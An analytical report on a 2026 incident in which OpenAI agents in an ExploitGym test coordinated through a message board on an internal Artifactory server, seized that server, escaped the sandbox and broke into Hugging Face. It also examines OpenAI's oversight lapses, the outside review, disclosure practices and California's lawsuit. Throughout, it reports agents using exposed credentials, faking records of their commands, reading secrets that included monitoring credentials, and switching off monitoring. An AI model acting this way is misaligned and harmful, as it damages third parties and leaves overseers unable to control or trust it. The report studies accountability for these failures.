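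Agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate. During training in May, some began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents got past OpenAI's controls by exploiting software flaws and using login details that other people had left exposed online.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI staff knew | Who could stop the run | What they decided |
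|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not identify the team or its powers | No recorded decision |
| 27 June | Responders had traced a security alert to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff gave advice; OpenAI does not name anyone with the final say | The run could continue |
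| 5–7 July | Responders had found that an intruder had administrator control of Artifactory | Responders took the server offline; OpenAI does not name who approved the restart | Rebuild the server and resume the tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody knew about the intrusion into Hugging Face | Nobody knew there was a reason to | No decision; the tests continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face had announced the break-in | Not stated | No recorded decision |
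| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the announcement | Not stated | Ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Responders had traced a new alert to ExploitGym | Incident responders | Begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Responders had connected the agents to the break-in | Incident responders | Tell Hugging Face and block new ExploitGym runs |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI knew which models had taken part | Not named | Shut down the prototype and related models in stages |

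### What staff knew in May and June

OpenAI does not say what the internal team did after its observation in late May. The team may have thought the problem was familiar. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* reports that an anonymous employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes.

Other agents had also overstepped their permissions around then. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists two cases that OpenAI discovered on 25 May. In one, a model used an exposed access key without authorisation, and in the other, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. OpenAI has not linked either case to Hugging Face, but they make it harder to treat the late May observation as isolated.

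The evidence is much clearer for 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders investigated and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They apparently missed that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before.

Staff may have let the tests continue because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert about hacking would look less alarming than usual. This is a guess, and it would be a weak excuse, because each agent had an assigned target and OpenAI's own software server was not meant to be one.

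### Why the tests restarted on 7 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it crash. The next day, responders found unauthorised accounts and other signs of a takeover. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but OpenAI describes this as a side effect.

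The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board.

OpenAI said the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the July response. But its own responders had identified the board eight days before. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether nobody passed this finding to the leaders or someone passed it on without making clear why it mattered.

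Not knowing about the board also only partly explains the restart, because responders already knew about the takeover and had revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI's report to JFrog suggests that the company recognised the flaw as new. If it understood that its agents had found the flaw, it had reason to expect them to find more. OpenAI did take precautions beyond fixing that flaw, including restricting what agents could ask the server to do, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, but does not say whether it repeated the tests after the rebuild.

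### How OpenAI learned about the intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement.

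The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face "in its capacity as a Hugging Face customer" to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. This suggests the people asking did not suspect their own company's agents. Hugging Face had blamed an autonomous AI agent system, and OpenAI had cleaned up after its own agents less than two weeks earlier, so it should have checked whether they were responsible. OpenAI does not record whether anyone raised the possibility.

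An alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI therefore connected its agents to the attack partly because Hugging Face had caught the intrusion itself. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026).

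By 23 July staff had reported that all work using the prototype's family of models had stopped. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another copy from the same family that was still running. OpenAI evidently did not have a complete list of where these models were in use.

### Why nobody was watching the agents

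OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for misconduct. It used this software on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. Wanting to measure the models' full abilities is a good reason to remove safeguards that make them refuse a task, but it doesn't explain why there was no monitor, which can watch the agents without making the task harder.

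OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the software it had in July might not have done as well.

Executives had apparently received a warning about the gap. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

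If this account is right, the executives considered the warning and chose speed, so "ignored" is slightly the wrong word. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

The emails are only indirect evidence about July. The published account does not tie them to ExploitGym, and the prototype had no release date, although GPT-5.6 Sol may have had one. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, but nothing published shows that either man knew about the June alert or approved the July restart.

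Workload may have mattered too. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the company told Reuters that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

### The argument over "rogue" agents

In its post, OpenAI calls the agents misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims it did not intend, and warns of "dangerous actions that no human directed". CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly wrote, "No human directed this intrusion." News headlines often called the agents "rogue".

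*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that all this language directs attention to the software and away from the managers who set its goals and limits. The group, which includes the Princeton researcher Mihir Kshirsagar, is different from the Nguyen and colleagues who wrote *No One to Blame*. Their article draws on their report for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. That report analyses the incident in terms of "AI model hazards", which it defines as "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which companies can be held accountable".

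They describe the incident as a 64-day sequence of operational failures, from 26 May to 29 July. The count is correct, but the period covers two problems. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on day 54 and spent the remaining ten days tracking down other uses of the models. The important intervals for preventing the break-in are the 14 days between the June alert and the first breach on 11 July, and the four days between the restart and that breach.

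Some of their descriptions are also stronger than the documents they rely on.

| Nguyen and colleagues' description | What OpenAI's documents contain | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Staff "ignored" the signs in May | A team observed them; nothing on what it did next | Possible but unproven |
| Staff "overrode" the June alert | Responders investigated, then advised that the run need not stop | Broadly fair, though "overrode" hides the investigation |
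| OpenAI "deliberately loosened" its rules | The rules were stricter for some work than for other work | Overstated for network rules; OpenAI did deliberately switch off other safeguards |
| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages, listed under 27 June | Nothing on this figure for June | Misplaced in time |

The last figure comes from a review by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, that covered only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents sent those messages after OpenAI had rebuilt the server. Listing them under June makes it look as if the on-call staff had seen a much larger operation than they had.

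These mistakes do not undermine the main argument. On 27 June, people at OpenAI had important evidence and let the test continue. "Rogue agents" describes that decision poorly because the agents did not make it.

The models' behaviour can be evidence against OpenAI, although Nguyen and colleagues also warn that investigators who begin with it may end up building the company's defence. OpenAI reviewed the prototype's training and found that agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Training strengthens rewarded behaviour, so people investigating management need to know what the agents did and what OpenAI rewarded.

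Nobody wrote instructions to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI trained a persistent model, unintentionally rewarded some of its shortcuts, and then ran it without the monitor. It is therefore misleading for Marcus (2026) to claim, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, that so-called rogue agents do what someone programmed them to do. One agent even saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and declined to take part.

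### Can an unintended outcome still be someone's failure?

There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. But a lack of malice does not rule out carelessness. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent because it had not taken reasonable care, even though it did not intend its chatbot to mislead Jake Moffatt.

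Whether OpenAI took reasonable care depends largely on what it could have foreseen. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and lists three of them: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

By 27 June OpenAI had reason to know that some tasks might be impossible, because ExploitGym's creators had warned of this and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI had also trained the prototype to be persistent and given some agents far more computing effort than its public products allow. Its responders had seen the message board where agents discussed tasks. OpenAI later found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198.

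It was enough reason to stop that agents trained to keep trying, with their usual safeguards off, had already got past the limits on where they could go. A careful person could have known all three facts and still not predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but the decision to stop didn't depend on knowing the victim. NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* reports the view of Justin Cappos, a professor there, that AI models will pursue a goal by any available means unless explicitly trained otherwise. Some agents were an exception and refused to join in, but an organisation testing thousands of attempts has to plan for the agents that don't refuse.

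OpenAI is inconsistent about whether it should have responded sooner. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which admits only that an earlier response was possible. The post it published the same day changes "could" to "should", which admits that OpenAI fell short. The post also calls weaknesses in OpenAI's response to early warnings a contributing cause, which puts the company closer to its critics than the argument over the word "rogue" suggests.

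Responsibility for the failure is harder to assign. The May team may have seen one odd agent, the June responders a test behaving strangely, and the July leaders a damaged server that engineers had repaired. Even if each group acted reasonably on what it knew, the company could still have been careless, because it decided how its staff shared warnings and when they had to stop a test. Bovens's approach of treating the organisation as the actor suits this case.

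Focusing on individuals would also be risky here. OpenAI's documents record only one explicit judgement that a run need not stop, which on-call staff gave as advice on 27 June. Those staff could easily become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for decisions made above them, such as running the tests without a monitor. They deserve more of the blame if they disregarded clear rules, but OpenAI has not published the rules they were working under.

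### Who had the power to stop a run?

OpenAI was technically able to stop the ExploitGym runs, since responders did so on 19 July. Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger claim that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable. The events of 8 July are some evidence against this, because the agents escaped again about a day after the restart, despite OpenAI's repairs. Stopping the test would have controlled the agents much more reliably than repairing the server and hoping they stayed inside.

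Nobody outside the company can tell who had the authority to stop a run in June. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one, and it is building tools to halt tests across the company. These promises suggest that authority was unclear and that stopping a test everywhere was difficult, although OpenAI admits neither directly. The published accounts also leave several factual questions open:

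- whom the internal team told in late May
- why the on-call staff thought the run could continue on 27 June, and who received their advice
- who approved the restart on 7 July, and whether that person knew about the June alert
- whether anyone suspected OpenAI's agents on 16 or 17 July
- what instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which Forlini notes are missing from the technical report

Meeting notes, the responders' messages and the approval for the restart could answer most of these.

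OpenAI now requires staff responding to the most severe alerts from its new monitoring system to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert came from a different tool, and OpenAI might not have put it in the most severe category. But the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed it as a false alarm under the new rule.

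## How complete and independent is the public record of OpenAI's incidents?

OpenAI wrote most of the public record of its own incidents. The main exception is a review of the Hugging Face attack by three outside researchers, who spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their findings about the agents are detailed and fairly well checked. But the researchers did not examine what OpenAI's staff knew or why the tests continued, because the questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover those topics.

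### The terms of the review

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes the terms of the review along with its findings. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the reviewers could publish both. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

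| Term | What it was |
|---|---|
| Time on the premises | Two days planned, 29 to 31 July; OpenAI invited the researchers back for 5–6 and 15–16 August |
| Dates in scope | 26 June to 13 July, set by OpenAI; almost all the data came from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models, which the researchers valued at about $400,000 |
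| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test, ExploitGym, had contributed to the misbehaviour.

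The answer to OpenAI's question could have given the company an excuse, since a badly designed test would shift some blame to the people who built it. The researchers found that impossible tasks, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the total, led agents to look for ways to cheat. But they also pointed out that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them enough computing budget to run for days.

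### What the researchers did not examine

Wijk and colleagues listed several subjects as out of scope:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of incidents
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

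The review's date range excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the review. The researchers had not seen the report beforehand and did not check its claims.

The period under review included 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the run could continue, and 7 July, when the tests restarted. But all seven questions were about the agents and the test, so the review contains no finding on who made either decision or why.

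Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which was therefore less independent than METR by the usual measure, but the firm worked out who had learned of the dragging and when. OpenAI's outside reviewers charged no fee and had no comparable task. As a result, readers know more about what Cruise's managers knew in October 2023 than about what OpenAI's managers knew in July 2026.

### Was the review independent?

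There is a good case that METR's report was not independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could cut the text. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made changes in response. METR depends on companies inviting it in, and Wijk and colleagues worried that a bad experience might discourage companies from letting in outsiders after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

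According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, an OpenAI spokesperson later told CNBC that the company had "commissioned and published a separate independent report". If the spokesperson meant this review, the wording is odd, because the researchers took no fee and METR and Redwood published it themselves.

The researchers' main defence is their statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They flagged cuts to some figures and to details of how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

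The statement is a useful safeguard, because OpenAI would have been embarrassed if the researchers had refused to sign it. But it covers only what mattered to their conclusions, so it leaves out a document about who approved the restart, which would not have affected any of the seven answers.

The researchers also used their access to press for better evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that saw the message board but didn't join the attack. After the researchers complained about gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for any contact with the main board. Some were duplicates from the first set.

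They then drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small pieces missing. OpenAI had no obvious reason to allow this check if it was hiding a large group of agents.

Two weaknesses in the evidence had little to do with OpenAI's control over the review. First, the agents had learned to fake parts of their records by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The researchers found this in at least 96 transcripts, and every example looked like a small trial. Second, they could not rule out subtler examples that they had missed.

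The other weakness was that many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

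On balance, the review is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Its findings were independent, but its scope was not. In Bovens's terms, the researchers were a forum that could ask questions and publish a judgement, but only about the agents, and only because OpenAI had given them access. They had no power to make OpenAI answer or to impose consequences.

### The three dismissals

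Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood review, and Balesni says he helped investigate the attack. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

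KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and The Indian Express (2026) carried their accounts.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; he thinks OpenAI objected to his warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning |
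| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets | He never shared any |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

Korbak says OpenAI told him this verbally, gave no details and put nothing in writing.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. It did not identify the information, the policies or any unauthorized recipient.

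The two sides may disagree less about what happened than about whether it was misconduct. Korbak accepts that he talked to METR a great deal, and OpenAI does not claim that talking to METR was wrong in itself. An employee who has permission to speak to an evaluator can still disclose confidential information, and a company that regrets an embarrassing report can decide afterwards that ordinary cooperation went too far. Neither explanation fits Wang's case well, because the complaint against her concerned an executive's inbox.

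To judge between them, an outsider would need the policies, the messages, the findings of OpenAI's investigation and some idea of how the company had treated other employees who did similar things. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal and often protects the employee, but here the employees had made the dispute public, and Balesni had invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

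State officials had already raised the risk of retaliation. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* describes an August letter in which 15 states asked OpenAI to ensure that no staff suffered for "protected whistleblowing activity". Authorised conversations with a private evaluator might not count as such activity.

The dismissals could make the next review harder, even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. Wijk and colleagues relied on staff who answered questions freely and helped them understand the data. An employee who saw the main contact for the last review escorted out of the building has a reason to say less. The evidence that staff are now saying less comes from the three researchers, who are not neutral.

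*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 16 November OpenAI announced four outside evaluators to monitor its systems during pre-release testing. If "pre-release" covers only models that OpenAI plans to release, the evaluators might not monitor a model like the July prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release and which supplied about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack.

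### Incidents that OpenAI chose to disclose

For most other incidents, OpenAI's own account is the only one available to the public, and the company has not always volunteered it. In spring 2026 its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI officials had known about this and decided not to disclose it, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. The company acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders had reported them, including an intrusion into the software package service RubyGems.

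The explanation about the wiki has some basis, since companies can't publish every odd thing that software does. But it let OpenAI use a category meant for break-ins to decide what the public should know about agents acting without permission, and the category is unlikely to matter to the owner of a hijacked website.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment and reports on six cases, the earliest from October 2025. Two of the cases were the exposed access key and the uploaded file that OpenAI had discovered in May. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that any employee can now flag a case for publication, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI said the six reports were not a full account of known cases and did not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

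The framework improves on OpenAI's earlier practice, which the company called "ad hoc". But the company still decides which cases qualify, and no outside body can check the ones it leaves out.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face caught its attackers itself, but other victims may depend on OpenAI to tell them about an intrusion, and they can't demand an explanation until they know it happened.

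The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI's agents reached foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

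One of these sites was reportedly a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly discovered the access in August, notified the Australian government on 10 September and admitted the incident at a parliamentary hearing in October. The June access has the strongest support because it appears in a court filing.

If the later dates are right, OpenAI took at least a month to notice what its models had done, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it made the discovery. The first delay suggests a failure of monitoring. Ten days might be a reasonable time to work out which systems the agents had touched, but forty would be much harder to defend, because the government could not examine its own logs or fix the weakness until it knew about the incident. A brief early warning would have helped even if OpenAI did not yet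 understand what had happened.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in October that the company had notified affected organisations. Readers cannot tell from his statement whether the notices were prompt without a date of discovery and a date of notice for each organisation.

### More than 80 losses of control

California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly or outside researchers have found. The source for the admission is the state's complaint, not a document OpenAI published. In the reply quoted by NPR and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri neither confirmed nor disputed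 the number. He said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

The gap between the private and public counts of incidents is hard to measure. Neither NPR nor the complaint's introduction gives the circulated figure of 27 public incidents, which would leave at least 54 undisclosed. ITPro mentions 27 instances in which OpenAI caught models altering the summaries they used to continue their work, but all of these belong to just one of the six September reports.

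That report also shows how much the total number of incidents depends on what is counted as one. OpenAI treated 27 altered summaries as one case. The attorney general also describes the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents, as one incident. Someone else might count the takeover of the Artifactory server in June, the escape on 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face as three incidents.

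The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, and descriptions of the 80 incidents vary. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", while Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* refers to at least 80 reported cyber incidents. The two descriptions are not equivalent, because an agent can exceed its permissions without attacking anyone. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

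The words "during testing" may also exclude agents that OpenAI's employees use in their daily work. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in early October that some of its internally deployed agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. It is unclear whether the 80 include any such cases.

California blames the uncertainty on OpenAI's lack of transparency and says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Even a complete list of the incidents OpenAI found would not establish how many occurred, because agents that can disable monitoring can also keep OpenAI from detecting incidents.

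## What can governments compel an AI company to disclose or change?

OpenAI decides which of its incidents to publish, and California is trying to change that in court. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other cases in which its agents acted without permission. Mint describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI test its models more safely. The case could also bring out records OpenAI has kept private, since each side can demand evidence from the other. According to IBTimes UK, no court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

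### What California has to prove

California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state needs to prove only one of the three.

A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money by believing it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it was not using its monitoring software on the ExploitGym tests, so if it had promised to monitor all such tests, that promise was false. A general assurance that OpenAI takes safety seriously would be much harder for the state to use, because courts tend to treat such statements as opinion. This part of the case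 therefore depends on exactly what OpenAI said and when.

To show that a practice was "unlawful", California must prove that OpenAI broke some other law. Hacking laws are the obvious candidates, but they usually require that someone gained access knowingly or intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. If California relies on a hacking law, it will have to persuade the judge that running the agents after the June warnings meets that requirement.

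Courts have used several standards to decide whether a practice is "unfair", and a common one weighs the harm it does against the reasons for it. Under that standard, OpenAI will find it easier to defend switching off some safeguards than leaving the tests unmonitored.

The second claim is public nuisance. In California, a nuisance is something that harms people's health or interferes with their property or enjoyment of life, and it is public if it affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that the interference was substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI created or helped create it. Typical examples are a polluted river or a blocked road, but in 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous.

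OpenAI can object that its agents attacked one company for two and a half days and that the attack is over, so there is no public nuisance left to stop. California answers that the nuisance is the unsafe testing, which puts anyone with an internet connection at risk. Other incidents make it easier to argue that this danger is public and continuing. Those in the complaint include intrusions or interference at RubyGems, a German wiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

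California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", and the on-call staff's findings of 27 June support much of that. But the complaint simplifies the events when it says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders began stopping the tests on 19 July and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files the next day, before they contacted Hugging Face.

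### What a judge could order

The most important remedy would be an injunction, a court order requiring OpenAI to take or stop certain actions. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, but it can weaken voluntary safeguards at any time. If it violated an injunction, the judge could hold it in contempt.

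California also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. The state also listed 100 unnamed defendants, so it may be able to add other companies or individuals once it knows more about who did what.

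The size of the penalty depends mostly on what the judge counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person who received a misleading statement | 1 million (an invented figure) | $5 billion |

In a 1973 case about encyclopaedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who received a false statement. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading materials about pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per violation. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the incidents. Cruise's government penalties were also for what the company had said or left out.

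Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange evidence, might also produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". California could use it to answer questions that OpenAI has left open, such as who approved the restart on 7 July.

The public might still see little of this. OpenAI can withhold legal advice, as Workday did with its bias tests, and ask the judge to keep commercially sensitive documents confidential. Myrow also says that the case may settle before trial. A settlement could include strict conditions on testing and still leave the public without an account of who made the decisions, as Uber's settlement with Elaine Herzberg's family did.

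### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta opened his investigation in September. On 1 October he announced that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). If a company refuses to comply, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to. Bonta filed his lawsuit about six weeks after announcing the subpoena.

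California says OpenAI's response consisted of publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about some of the incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow reports that the company says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

The two accounts are compatible. A company can give several briefings and still not hand over the documents investigators need to check what they were told. In October 2023, regulatory officials who relied on Cruise's presentation missed the dragging. But six weeks is not long to collect and review records of more than 80 incidents, and California has not shown in its introduction how much time it gave OpenAI or how broad its demands were. The investigation did produce an important admission from OpenAI that it had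 lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

OpenAI's main public defence, that it is not the only laboratory with this problem, is correct. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under the same Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model. Private groups have a harder task than the state, because they must show that they lost money or property.

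If OpenAI's rivals ran similar tests with the same gaps in monitoring, that would be a reason to investigate them as well, but it would not excuse OpenAI. It could help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's usual standard, though that standard might be too low.

### Who else can demand evidence?

Several other authorities are asking questions, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Authority | What it has done | Can it compel evidence? |
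|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Served subpoenas, then sued | Yes, by subpoena and through the lawsuit |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Opened an investigation of several AI companies | Yes, by formal demands that a court can enforce |
| Fifteen states led by Iowa | Sent OpenAI a letter in August | Not by letter; attorneys general generally have subpoena powers they could use |
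| Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | Not on his own; a Senate committee can authorise a subpoena |
| New York's attorney general | Served a subpoena in an earlier investigation by several states | Yes, but that investigation concerned ChatGPT |

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, has the widest reach. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that its investigation began in the summer, and NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, reports that this was before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agency was expected to seek testimony from executives and to examine METR, the nonprofit whose staff took part in the outside review of the attack. It could therefore collect evidence from both sides of that review.

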